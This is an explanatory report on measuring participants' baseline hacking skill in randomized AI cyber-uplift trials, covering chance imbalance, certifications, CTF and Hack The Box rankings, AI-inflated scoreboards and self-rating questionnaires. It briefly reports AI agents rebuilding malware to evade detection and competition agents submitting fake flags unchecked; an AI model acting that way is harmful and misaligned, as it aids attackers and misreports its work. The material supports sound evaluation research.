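# Measuring baseline hacking skill and stratifying participants in AI uplift trials

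## Why trials measure hacking skill before assigning AI access

An AI uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In a cybersecurity trial, researchers give all participants the same hacking tasks but let only one group, the AI arm, use the AI system. The other group, the control arm, works without it, often with a search engine and standard hacking tools. The uplift is the difference between the two arms' results. If 40% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm break into a target machine, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers may also compare how long people took, or how far they got before they ran out of time.

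Random assignment prevents participants from choosing their own arm. If they could choose, the more capable ones might gather in one arm, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the AI or the participants' ability had made the difference. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of the studies randomly assigned people to an AI arm or a control arm. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The interviewees worried that, even with random assignment, control participants might secretly use a chatbot, and that participants' expectations of AI could affect the results because they always know whether they have it.

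Governments and AI companies use these trials to judge how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit students, professionals and other volunteers instead. The result depends a good deal on how well those volunteers could already hack.

The tasks vary in length. In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the organisers hide a string of text (the flag) inside a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, and participants submit the string to prove that their attack worked. An attack chain is a sequence of dependent steps, such as finding a machine on the network, finding a flaw in it, exploiting the flaw, gaining administrator rights, and moving on to the next machine. A participant who gets stuck at one step can't show whether they could have completed the later ones. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential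 use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, used three such chains in a trial with 157 people.

A participant's baseline skill is how well they can hack without AI help, measured before the researchers assign them to an arm. (Paskov and colleagues reserve "baseline" for the reference point used to judge an uplift figure.) A skill tier is a band of participants with similar baseline skill, such as novices or experts. Researchers choose where each band begins and ends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber test tasks on four levels, and even the lowest assumes a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows computers but little about security. Many people would call that analyst a novice, but many other people are far less skilled.

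Trials measure hacking skill before assigning AI access because using the AI would affect a later measurement. A skill test at the end would pick up whatever participants had learned from the AI during the task, and a self-rating would partly reflect how well the task had just gone.

### How chance alone can produce an uplift

Suppose an AI system has no effect on a certain task. Skilled people solve it 60% of the time and novices 10%. Researchers recruit 20 of each and split them at random into two arms of 20. By chance, the AI arm gets more of the skilled people.

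| | Skilled people | Novices | Expected solves | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 12 | 8 | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 | 40% |
| Control arm | 8 | 12 | 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 | 30% |

The trial shows an uplift of 10 percentage points even though the AI is useless. This error equals the difference between the arms in their share of skilled people (60% minus 40%) times the difference in solve rate between skilled people and novices (60% minus 10%), or 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the imbalance were reversed, an AI that added 10 points for everybody would appear to do nothing.

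A random split of 20 skilled people and 20 novices is at least this lopsided, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. Larger trials reduce the problem slowly, because halving the typical error takes four times as many participants. The median trial size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues was 110 people. With that many participants and the same solve rates, chance differences in skill would still typically shift the estimate by about 5 points, which is as large as some of the effects researchers hope to detect.

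Measuring skill accurately beforehand lets researchers prevent or correct for an imbalance in skill between the arms. They can assign people separately within each skill tier, so that both arms get ten skilled people and ten novices. Or they can compare results within each tier afterwards. If 60% of the skilled people and 10% of the novices succeed in both arms, the comparison shows no uplift. Paskov and colleagues list reweighting for imbalance as a useful repair, though their interviewees saw it as a complement to good design, not a substitute.

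### Eligibility, balance and comparison

Besides balancing the arms, researchers use a skill measure to decide who may take part and to find out whether AI helps people more at some skill levels than at others. A measure that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Screening for eligibility requires the least precise measure of skill. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study inside Meta that drew 141 volunteers, of whom 97 were eligible and 62 finished. The only skill requirement was familiarity with a Linux terminal (the other criteria concerned employment status and country). Someone who cannot use a terminal would probably fail with or without AI, and would only add noise to the results. A measure used for screening has to be accurate only near the cut-off, so it need not distinguish good hackers from excellent ones. But the cut-off also determines whom the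 results describe, so it should correspond to a skill level that is meaningful outside the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of laboratory work, enrolled 153 participants, all novices. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. Because the trial included only novices, its results don't show how much the same AI would help a trained biologist.

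A skill score used to balance the trial's groups only has to predict performance on the trial's own task. Any ranking will do, even one with no natural zero and no agreed definition of "expert", as long as people near the top tend to do better. A poor score also does fairly little harm, because random assignment still keeps the comparison fair on average. It just leaves in some chance variation that a better score would have removed. As a rough rule, the share of that variation a score can remove is the square of its correlation with performance, so a correlation of 0.7 removes about half and one of 0.3 removes only 9%.

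Comparing the AI effect between tiers is much more demanding, because putting people in the wrong tier biases the result. Suppose AI adds 20 points for novices and nothing for experts, but one in five people in each tier belongs in the other. The trial will then measure an uplift of 16 points for the novice tier and 4 for the expert tier, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. Recruiting more people with the same labels will only make this wrong estimate more precise. The labels also need to match what readers understand by them. Readers told that "experts" gained nothing will think of professional attackers, and will be misled if the tier consisted of computer science students who had competed in a few CTFs.

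In the Meta study, 62 participants worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with both the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Each person served as their own control, so the study could not have arms of unequal skill, though people may improve in a second hour for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers still had to divide the participants into 31 experts and 31 novices. They relied on participants' own reports of their experience in offensive security, so any conclusion about which group gained more depends on the accuracy of those reports.

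### Why it matters who gets the uplift

Researchers do not rely on average uplift alone because the harm from cyberattacks depends on factors that differ between novices and experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected yearly damage from four such factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

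In a hypothetical example, 10,000 novices each attempt one attack a year, with a 1% chance of success and $20,000 in damage per success, for an expected total of $2 million a year. Ten experts also make one attempt each, with a 50% chance of success and $10 million in damage per success, for an expected total of $50 million. If AI access raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points, the novices cause another $20 million in damage a year through a thousand more small break-ins, while the experts cause another $10 million through one more large one. A trial that pooled the two groups would report only the 10-point increase, hiding this difference. The remedies also differ, because promptly patching known flaws stops many novices, but an expert may exploit a flaw that nobody has patched.

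AI help for novices matters because their lack of skill has been a defence. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Jarvis (2026), writing as the UK's security minister, told companies that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. If AI makes more people competent, the pool of capable attackers grows. Help for experts increases the severity of the worst attack that anyone can mount. A trial may miss this effect entirely if experts already solve every task, because their solve rate cannot rise, however much more damage AI would let them do outside the trial.

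Forecasters have long expected AI to help less skilled and more skilled attackers in different ways. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicted that less skilled criminals would get significant uplift in phishing, from a low base, but none in lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network). It saw a realistic possibility of uplift in malware and exploits for the most capable states. A year later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* expected skilled groups to get better at finding unknown flaws, and novices to gain in opportunistic and disruptive operations. Murray and colleagues used estimates from experts and simulated experts, and found no uniform pattern in favour of either low-level or high-level attackers across nine scenarios. Trials with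 a sound measure of skill are the obvious way to check these judgements.

Real-world cases now show AI helping attackers at both ends of the skill range. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist working with stolen access keys and a state espionage operator, each of whom sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The espionage operator also had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic selected these cases as notable, so they cannot show how common either kind of help is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They found that attackers' assessed technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. However,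 the score measures how worrying the misuse looked, not whether any attack succeeded.

Baseline skill still matters in trials of AI agents that can solve the tasks with little guidance. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the CTF challenges from the RAND trial to Claude Code, an AI agent that runs commands by itself, and it solved each of them in under an hour with little guidance. Suppose that everyone with such an agent solves the task in the earlier example. Skilled people would go from 60% to 100% and novices from 10% to 100%, an uplift of 40 points against 90. Results in the AI arm would no longer vary with skill, so the whole difference in uplift between the tiers would come from their success rates without AI. An error in measuring either rate would shift that difference by the same amount.

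### One score for several skills

Hacking involves several overlapping skills, and people specialise, so treating skill as a single quantity, as we have so far, is a simplification. Web exploitation means finding flaws in websites and the servers behind them. Network attacks involve mapping machines and moving between them. Binary exploitation means taking control of a running program by corrupting its memory. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Cryptography, in a CTF, mostly means breaking badly designed or badly used encryption.

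*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) suggests how rare it is to be skilled in every area of hacking. The 2019 edition of picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, set 124 problems in six categories. Of the 18,201 teams that solved at least one problem, 13 solved them all. Most teams surely never tried to, and difficulty explains some of the gap. But one problem called for professional reverse engineering tools and close knowledge of how a standard Linux library manages memory, which would be of little help in attacking a faulty login page.

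People classed as "novices" also vary widely in skill. The main subject of *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) had no hacking experience but had a background in systems engineering, and solved four of five CTF challenges with an AI framework. Someone without that background might have done much worse, yet a form that covered only hacking experience would have put both people in the same tier.

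A single skill score can misplace a specialist, and the consequences are worse when a task is an attack chain. Suppose a chain has one web step and one network step. A specialist succeeds at the web step 90% of the time and the network step 10% of the time, while a generalist succeeds at each half the time. Both average 50%, so an overall score puts them in the same tier. If the steps are independent, however, the specialist completes the chain 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and the generalist 25%. If AI then raises everyone's success rate on the network step to 60%, the specialist completes the chain 54% of the time and the generalist 30%, uplifts of 45 and 5 percentage points. Researchers who had labelled the specialist an expert because of the web score would report a large uplift for experts, even though the AI had helped a novice at networks.

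## Certifications, competition rankings and years of experience

Volunteers for a hacking trial usually have some record of their skill, such as a certificate, a competition ranking, or years of security work. Researchers can collect these records on a sign-up form in minutes, whereas a hacking test takes hours. But the records were created for other purposes. Certifiers want to tell employers who is ready for a job, and training platforms want users to keep coming back. A record can suit those purposes and still be a poor measure of how well someone hacks without AI.

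### What an OSCP holder has done

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a certificate in penetration testing, the job of breaking into an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026) describes the current exam. Candidates connect to a private network containing six vulnerable machines and have 23 hours and 45 minutes, including any sleep, to attack them. They then have another 24 hours to submit a written report.

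Three of the machines are independent and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's (privilege escalation). The other three form a small company network run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, and are worth 40 points in total. Candidates start this part with an ordinary employee's username and password, as if a breach had already happened, and try to take over the rest of the network. The pass mark is 70 out of 100. To score, candidates must submit the contents of a secret file from each machine, much as in a CTF, and document every step well enough for a competent reader to repeat it.

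Candidates can reach the 70 points needed to pass the OSCP in different ways. Someone who takes over the whole company network needs only unprivileged access to the three stand-alone machines. Someone who fully compromises the stand-alone machines needs just 10 of the 40 points for the company network. OffSec reports results only as pass or fail, so the certificate doesn't show which route a candidate took. If a trial's task is an attack chain through a company network, the first candidate has already done something similar, while the second may have barely started on the exam's network. OffSec also tests exploit development in separate, more specialised exams, so the OSCP is little evidence of that skill.

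For an AI trial, the exam's most useful feature is its ban on AI assistance. OffSec prohibits chatbots and other large language models in all but one of its exams because it considers using them similar to getting help from another person. The ban also covers the OSCP+ reporting phase. Proctors monitor every exam. Candidates may not use automatic exploitation tools, and they may use Metasploit, a popular toolkit of ready-made exploits, against only one machine. They don't have to switch off built-in features such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. A pass therefore doesn't prove that someone had no AI help, but it is roughly comparable to a result from a control arm with a search engine.

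TCM Security's *AI tools and certification exams* permits candidates for its practical certificates to use AI for support if they disclose where, why and how they used it, but they may not have it generate their answers. This may be a sensible test of how professionals now work, but a researcher can't tell from the certificate how well the holder would do without AI.

The date of an OSCP matters too. Since 1 November 2024, OffSec has awarded two certificates to everyone who passes the exam. The OSCP never expires, while the OSCP+ lapses after three years unless the holder renews it by passing another exam, or by collecting 120 education credits and paying an annual fee. No OSCP+ will expire before November 2027, so for now every active holder has passed the exam since late 2024. After that, some holders may have renewed through education credits without passing another exam. A plain OSCP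 may be many years old, and before the change candidates could earn up to 10 bonus points from course exercises, so 60 points on the exam were enough to pass.

Researchers should record the date and version of each certificate, not just whether a participant holds one. OffSec's *OSCP+ Candidate Handbook* lists identity checks for candidates and a policy on verifying certificates, so a study can confirm a claim with the issuer. This won't catch everyone who cheated, and OffSec asks the public to report people who offer to sit exams for others in *What should I do if I encounter or suspect cheating*.

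A multiple-choice certificate is much weaker evidence of hacking skill than a practical one. The Certified Ethical Hacker certificate, from the training company EC-Council, has a four-hour knowledge exam with 125 multiple-choice questions. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options each can expect to score 62.5%, whereas guessing is rarely enough to break into a machine. More importantly, each question states the problem to be solved. On a real network, much of the work is finding which of a hundred services is worth attacking, then working out why the first attempts failed. Multiple-choice exams do cover more topics in less time, so a full score report could help researchers measure breadth of knowledge. A certificate that shows only a pass omits most of that information.

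### Why lacking a certificate shows little

A certificate shows that its holder scored above a threshold on the day of the exam. People without one may have failed, but more often they never took the exam. In late 2024, OffSec charged $1,699 for two attempts at its exam without the course. Many capable people have no reason to pay that, especially those who already work in security.

Suppose 100 people apply to join a trial, and 40 of them could pass the OSCP exam now. Ten of those 40 hold the certificate. One of the other 60 also holds it but has forgotten most of the material.

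| | Holds the OSCP | Does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Could pass tomorrow | 10 | 30 |
| Could not pass | 1 | 59 |

Before seeing any certificates, a researcher would give each applicant a 40% chance of being able to pass. That chance rises to 91% (10 out of 11) for certificate holders but falls only to 34% (30 out of 89) for everyone else. If a study labelled the holders experts and the rest novices, nearly everyone in the expert tier would be skilled, but so would about one in three people in the novice tier. If the true uplift were 20 points for true novices and zero for true experts, as in the earlier example of mislabelled tiers, the study would measure an uplift of about 13 points in the novice tier and 2 points in the expert tier.

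It would also be generous to call OSCP holders "experts". SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) describes the certificate as a valuable credential for entry-level jobs in offensive security consulting. It also mentions the nickname "the LSAT for hackers", after the American law school admission test, which suggests a starting point rather than expertise. An OSCP is good evidence that a participant is not a novice, but it can't distinguish a first-year penetration tester from someone with a decade of difficult break-ins, because both have passed the same exam. Researchers also have to test separately how well the certificate predicts performance on a trial's own tasks, since the exam's realism doesn't establish this.

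### How CTFtime rates teams

Competition rankings seem to solve this problem, since they order even the strongest competitors. The main international ranking is on CTFtime, a website that lists CTF competitions and publishes their results. CTFtime gives each event a weight based on factors such as its tasks, organisation and public votes. A team then earns rating points according to its score and finishing place. Since 2017, only a team's ten best results in a year have counted.

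The published results of ångstromCTF 2023, which drew 1,299 teams, fit a simple formula:

rating points = event weight × (team's score ÷ winner's score + 1 ÷ finishing place)

The weight is 86.3. Five teams tied on the top score of 3,230. The first-placed team received 86.3 × (1 + 1) = 172.6 rating points, and the fifth received 86.3 × (1 + 1/5) = 103.6. Organisers usually break such ties by finishing time, so a team could receive 40% fewer rating points than the winner solely because it finished later.

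How often a team competes can matter more than how well it does. At events of this weight, a team that won all four competitions it entered in a year would have 690 points. A team that entered ten and earned the tenth-placed team's 86.9 points each time would rank higher, with 869. The ten-result limit stops teams from gaining points indefinitely by entering more events, but teams that compete rarely are still at a disadvantage.

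The bigger problem for a trial is that CTFtime rates teams, while researchers recruit individuals. Some events, such as WolvCTF 2024, set no limit on team size. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of solving any given challenge, independently. Together they solve 83% of the challenges (1 − 0.7⁵) and beat a lone player who solves 60%. Sorting participants by team rank would put all five above that player, who is twice as good as any of them. Real teams also divide the work by speciality, so a member of a top team may never have attempted a web challenge. *ctf glicko2* (niklasb), an alternative rating built on CTFtime's 2016 results, adjusts its method because some teams fielded very different numbers of players at different events. The adjustment makes comparisons between teams fairer but doesn't show what any one member contributed.

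A study can ask participants which challenges they personally solved and request a written solution or confirmation from the team captain. Logs of which account submitted each flag help a little, but the person who submitted a flag may not be the one who found it.

### How Hack The Box ranks individuals

Hack The Box is a company whose users practise by breaking into vulnerable machines and solving smaller challenges. It ranks individuals, which avoids the team problem. Its *Introduction to HTB Labs* explains that rank depends on "ownership", the share of currently active content the user has solved. Gaining administrator access to a machine counts as 1, ordinary user access as a half, and a challenge as a tenth. Users become a "Hacker" above 20% ownership, a "Pro Hacker" above 45%, an "Elite Hacker" above 70% and a "Guru" above 90%.

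Free users have 20 active machines. If there were also 100 active challenges, the maximum would be 20 + 10 + 10 = 40. Someone who fully compromised six machines would have 6 × 1.5 = 9, or 22.5%, and would rank as a Hacker. Difficulty doesn't affect the calculation, so six "Easy" machines count for as much as six "Insane" ones. Harder machines earn more points, but points determine leaderboard position, not rank. The highest ranks are more informative, because nobody can own over 90% of the content while avoiding the hard part.

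Reaching those ranks takes a lot of free time. Hack The Box retires one machine and releases another every week, so the set of 20 turns over in about five months. A user who breaks into one new machine a month and does no challenges will own at most about five of the current 20, which is under 19% in this example, so they will never reach Hacker rank, however good they are. A student who spends every evening on the site may outrank a professional who has less free time.

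Ranks also persist after people stop hacking, so an Elite Hacker may not have logged in for years. When a machine retires, users lose the points and ownership it gave them, but Hack The Box lets them keep their rank because they have already proven their skill. Researchers can spot inactive accounts by asking participants for their current ownership percentage and the date of their last solve.

A newer Hack The Box score is even less suitable for a trial. In April 2026, the company introduced HTB XP, a lifetime total that can only go up and is meant to reflect a user's total effort (*Make every step count with HTB XP*, 2026). Fully compromising a "Hard" machine earns 850 XP before any bonus, while answering 43 questions in the most basic course modules earns 860. A patient beginner can therefore overtake a talented newcomer, though the score may well encourage people to keep learning.

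Researchers can check who owns a Hack The Box account fairly easily by asking participants to log in during enrolment, because the site's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows each person one account and forbids sharing it. They can't check whether the participant, another person or an AI solved the machines.

### What AI has done to the scoreboards

A rank earned with AI does not measure unassisted skill, and by 2026 many ranks almost certainly reflected AI use. The largest body of evidence comes from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon competition. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, April 2026) presents six years of its results and examines closely the teams ranked 6th to 50th, which used to differ in how many of the hard challenges they could solve.

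| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026, 2,978 teams competed, and the top 50 all solved every challenge, so only their finishing times separated them. In 2019, only 13 teams solved every challenge, although about six times as many competed. The problems differed, but it is hard to believe that students improved this much by themselves. The 2022 points gap is not directly comparable, because that year had more challenges.

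The change reached beginners as well. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time competitors solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half did in 2026. Across the whole field, the solve rate for hard challenges rose from 5–7% to above 18%. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years to five minutes. A few teams with fast AI agents could produce that drop on their own, so the rise in solve rates across the field is better evidence of a general change.

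Kearns and colleagues did not observe how people solved the challenges, so they infer AI use from the pattern of results. They considered whether easier challenges, leaked solutions or stronger entrants could explain the speed-up instead. They report that difficulty stayed stable and that the speed-up began as soon as the competition opened, before leaked answers would normally spread. Their evidence against stronger entrants is weaker. They point out that newcomers improved while returning competitors did not. Of the people who came back before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who came back after 2023. But percentile ranks are relative, so returning competitors can slip simply because the newcomers are better. At least some participants certainly used AI, as several wrote to the organisers to explain that their agents had found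 fake flags online and submitted them unchecked.

Professional competitions show the same trend. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers the company's 2026 contest for corporate security teams, in which teams could register AI agents under their own accounts. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had registered agents, as had 33 of the top 100. The agents may not have caused the high placings, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The company compared AI-assisted and human-only teams more directly in another contest, NeuroGrid. The counts of registered agents are also only a minimum for AI use, because players can paste problems into a chatbot without telling anyone.

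Competitors have largely stopped treating open online scoreboards as a measure of human skill. Kabir, who played for a team near the top of CTFtime until the end of 2025, argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that results now depend partly on who can afford to run the most agents. Kabir adds that bans on AI are almost impossible to enforce online, and that the latest models can solve some of Hack The Box's "Insane" challenges from a single prompt. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* describes improving one's AI agents, rather than learning, as the most competitive strategy. In *RITSEC 2026*, sylvie writes that many players thought they could not place well in one 2026 qualifier without AI. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of AI, but relied on the teams to police themselves. These are the opinions of people who miss the old competitions, but they are consistent with the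 picoCTF figures.

The resulting error can make AI look more useful to experts than it is. Suppose real experts solve a trial's task 60% of the time without AI and 80% with it, an uplift of 20 points. Suppose also that a quarter of the "expert" tier earned their rank with AI, and solve the task 10% of the time without it and 80% with it. The tier's control arm will succeed 47.5% of the time (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%), so the measured uplift will be 32.5 points, 12.5 points too high because of the misclassified participants.

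Older competition results are less likely to reflect help from AI. The picoCTF pattern held through 2024 but not in 2026, while Kabir dates the first effects on medium-difficulty challenges to GPT-4, released in 2023. A ranking from 2022 is therefore fairly good evidence of unassisted skill at that time, but the person may have improved or lost skill since. Results from supervised, in-person events can be recent with less risk of AI help. For a recent online rank, researchers can ask how the participant used AI, though they will have to trust the answer.

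### Years of experience

Almost everyone can state how long they have worked in security, even without a certificate or ranking. AISI defines the upper three of its four task levels partly by years of experience. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates expert-level tasks with at least ten years of human experience, and the report's glossary places "practitioners" between three and ten. The report is inconsistent about "apprentice", the level for beginners in the profession. The glossary gives one to three years, but the summary gives under one year.

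Researchers should be careful about using these bands to classify participants, because AISI designed them to grade tasks. Its definitions are also inconsistent, since someone with 18 months in the job is an apprentice under one and above that level under the other. The bands depend on more than years of experience. A specialist in one area can count as a practitioner without three years' experience, and an expert must have deep knowledge of both attack and defence. AISI also counts years of cybersecurity work in general, and its examples of practitioners include analysts who monitor networks for intrusions. A question about years of cybersecurity experience would therefore not distinguish someone who spent ten years writing security policies from someone who spent ten years breaking into networks.

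Research on expertise gives only modest support for using years of experience to measure performance. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that long experience alone doesn't bring people to their best, and that this takes practice aimed at specific weaknesses. McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988) combined many studies in *Job Experience Correlates of Job Performance* and found an average correlation of 0.32 between experience and performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2019) later reviewed research on experience gained before joining an employer, which is closer to what a trial asks about, and found a correlation of 0.06. Based on the squared correlations, accounting for years of experience would remove about 10% of the chance variation due to skill in the first case and less than 0.5% in the second.

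When a field changes quickly, more experienced people can even perform worse. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors and found that in about half of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured. One likely reason is that some doctors keep following what they learned in training after the evidence has changed. Hacking techniques also go out of date quickly, so a good deal of what an experienced hacker knows may be obsolete.

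None of these studies tested hackers, and the low correlations probably understate how useful years of experience would be in a mixed trial. Employers mostly hire people who can do the job, which leaves less variation in skill for experience to explain. A trial may include both working penetration testers and people who have never opened a terminal, and the difference between no experience and three years will usually reflect a difference in skill. McDaniel and colleagues found that experience mattered most in groups that had little of it. A cut-off at ten years would separate people with eight years from people with fifteen, a difference that is much less informative.

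Researchers can check paid experience against a CV, an employer's reference or a contract. Hobbyists have no such paperwork, and the criminals whom trials are meant to represent would be unlikely to supply it. In either case, researchers would learn more by asking how many systems the person has attacked with permission in the past year, what kinds, how much of the work they did themselves, and whether they used AI. Someone who has personally run eight penetration tests in the past year, two of them against Active Directory networks, is easier to assign to a skill level than someone who reports only "six years in security".

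## Self-ratings and skill questionnaires

When a volunteer has no certificate or ranking, researchers can ask how good they are. The quickest way is a single rating, such as a label from "beginner" to "expert". Researchers can also ask which hacking tasks on a checklist the person has done, or use a self-efficacy scale, on which people rate their confidence in doing specific tasks. Each method takes minutes, but the answers depend on how people see themselves and sometimes on what they stand to gain.

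### A single rating

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, the study in which a novice solved four of five CTF challenges with AI, also includes a survey of 29 people who had tried the Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, a national CTF. The first question was "How would you rate your penetration testing and hacking skills?" Six people chose "beginner", 13 "intermediate", six "advanced" and four "expert".

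*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* did not define these labels. Respondents had to decide whether to compare themselves with classmates or with professionals, whether to rate their best area or an average of all areas, and whether to count what they could do with AI. The last choice probably mattered, because about 69% had used AI tools in penetration testing.

The labels still seem to reflect skill to some extent. On one easy binary exploitation challenge, two of the four beginners who tried it succeeded, as did all 14 intermediate, advanced and expert respondents who tried it. If the labels were unrelated to skill, both failures would fall among the beginners only about 4% of the time. But this challenge can't show whether the upper three labels differ, because everyone in those groups solved it, and only four people tried the hardest cryptography challenge, too few to settle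 the question. Respondents also reported their own solves, so anyone who exaggerated their skill may have exaggerated their results too.

### Checklists and confidence scales

With a checklist, researchers ask people what they have done. A question such as "Have you ever gained administrator access to a machine from an ordinary user account?" has a factual answer, unlike "Are you advanced?" However, someone who did this once by following a walkthrough can tick the same box as someone who does it every week. A good checklist therefore also covers how often and how recently people have done each task, and what help they had.

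A self-efficacy scale measures confidence. Votipka, Abrokwa and Mazurek (2020), in *Building and Validating a Scale for Secure Software Development Self-Efficacy*, wanted a quick substitute for time-consuming practical tests of secure programming. They collected 57 tasks from four industry frameworks and asked 22 experts, who averaged 20 years of experience, to reject unsuitable tasks and suggest missing ones, which resulted in a list of 58. They turned each task into a statement beginning "I can", tested the wording on eight developers, and had 157 more rate their confidence in each statement from 1 to 5.

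They then dropped 13 statements that more than 5% of respondents had skipped or not understood. They dropped another 27 based on factor analysis, a method of finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. When they gave the remaining 18 to a new sample of 146 developers, three no longer fitted their group. The final scale has the other 15 items, nine on finding and mitigating vulnerabilities and six on communicating about security.

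Respondents answered these items very consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely people's answers to different items agree) of 0.92 out of a possible 1. As expected, developers who had never found a vulnerability scored 18% lower on the vulnerability items than those who had found one.

But someone who overrates themselves by one point on every item will still look perfectly consistent, and adding items won't remove the error. Votipka and colleagues compared their scale only with other self-reports, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing against actual skill. The scale may also partly measure general self-confidence. Its two groups of items correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 with a general self-efficacy scale, which the researchers treated as no relationship because neither correlation was statistically significant. But they had planned for about 40 people per comparison,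 which is enough to reliably detect only correlations above about 0.43.

A hacking trial would need different items, since explaining security risks to company leaders has little to do with breaking into a machine. The researchers also dropped a statement about fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected input to make it fail) because 14% of developers didn't understand it. That was sensible for a scale meant for all developers, but in a hacking trial it would be useful to know which participants had never heard of fuzzing.

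### Which questions track performance

Research on programmers gives a better idea of which questions work, because it compares people's answers with their results. In *Measuring Programming Experience* (2012), Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 128 students at three German universities. The students then had 40 minutes for ten tasks, most of which involved reading code and working out what it would print. The researchers correlated each answer with the number of tasks solved.

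| Question | Correlation with tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Programming experience, from 1 to 10 | 0.54 |
| Experience compared with classmates | 0.40 |
| Years of programming | 0.36 |
| Experience with object-oriented programming | 0.35 |
| Experience compared with experts of 20 years' standing | 0.29 |
| Number of programming courses taken | 0.14 |
| Years of programming on larger projects, such as in a company | 0.00 |

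The plain 1-to-10 rating did best. Squaring the correlation gives a rough estimate that it would remove about 29% of the chance variation due to skill, which is a lot for a question that takes ten seconds. But only 70 students answered it because of a technical fault, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.7, and the rating's lead over the comparison with classmates may be luck.

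The researchers also looked for the best combination of questions. They found that the comparison with classmates and experience with logical programming, a style that few of the students knew well, together explained 24% of the variation in results. The researchers suggest that students who had explored an unusual style were more interested in programming generally. That may be right, but the logical programming question alone had a correlation of only 0.13 with results, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis used just 48 students. A trial shouldn't rely on this pair of questions unless they also predict results in a new sample.

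The zero for work on larger projects also needs careful interpretation, because most second-year students have done little or no professional work and the question could hardly distinguish between them. Feigenspan and colleagues warn that their results apply to students and that years of experience may work better for professionals. Feigenspan, now named Siegmund, offers the questionnaire, tasks and data on a web page also titled *Measuring Programming Experience*, so other researchers can repeat the test with different people.

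A later experiment also supports using self-ratings. Peitek, Bergum and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, had 37 people read up to 32 pieces of Java code. Common measures of experience predicted speed and correctness poorly, while people's estimates of their own ability were fairly accurate.

The evidence for self-ratings is less encouraging in cybersecurity. *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* (2017) reports that a short quiz predicted how well learners did in a hacking game, but self-assessment did not. This may be because programming students get regular marks and see how their classmates are doing, while people new to hacking may have had no such feedback to help them judge their own level.

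### Why people misreport their skill

Even honest self-ratings are hard to compare, because people measure themselves against those around them. Suppose researchers recruit 50 students and 50 professional penetration testers, and ask everyone whether they are better than their peers. If half of each group say yes, the "skilled" and "unskilled" tiers will each contain 25 students and 25 professionals. The question about classmates worked in the German study because all the students had reached a similar stage of similar courses. A more varied group needs a common reference point, such as a description of what someone at each level can do.

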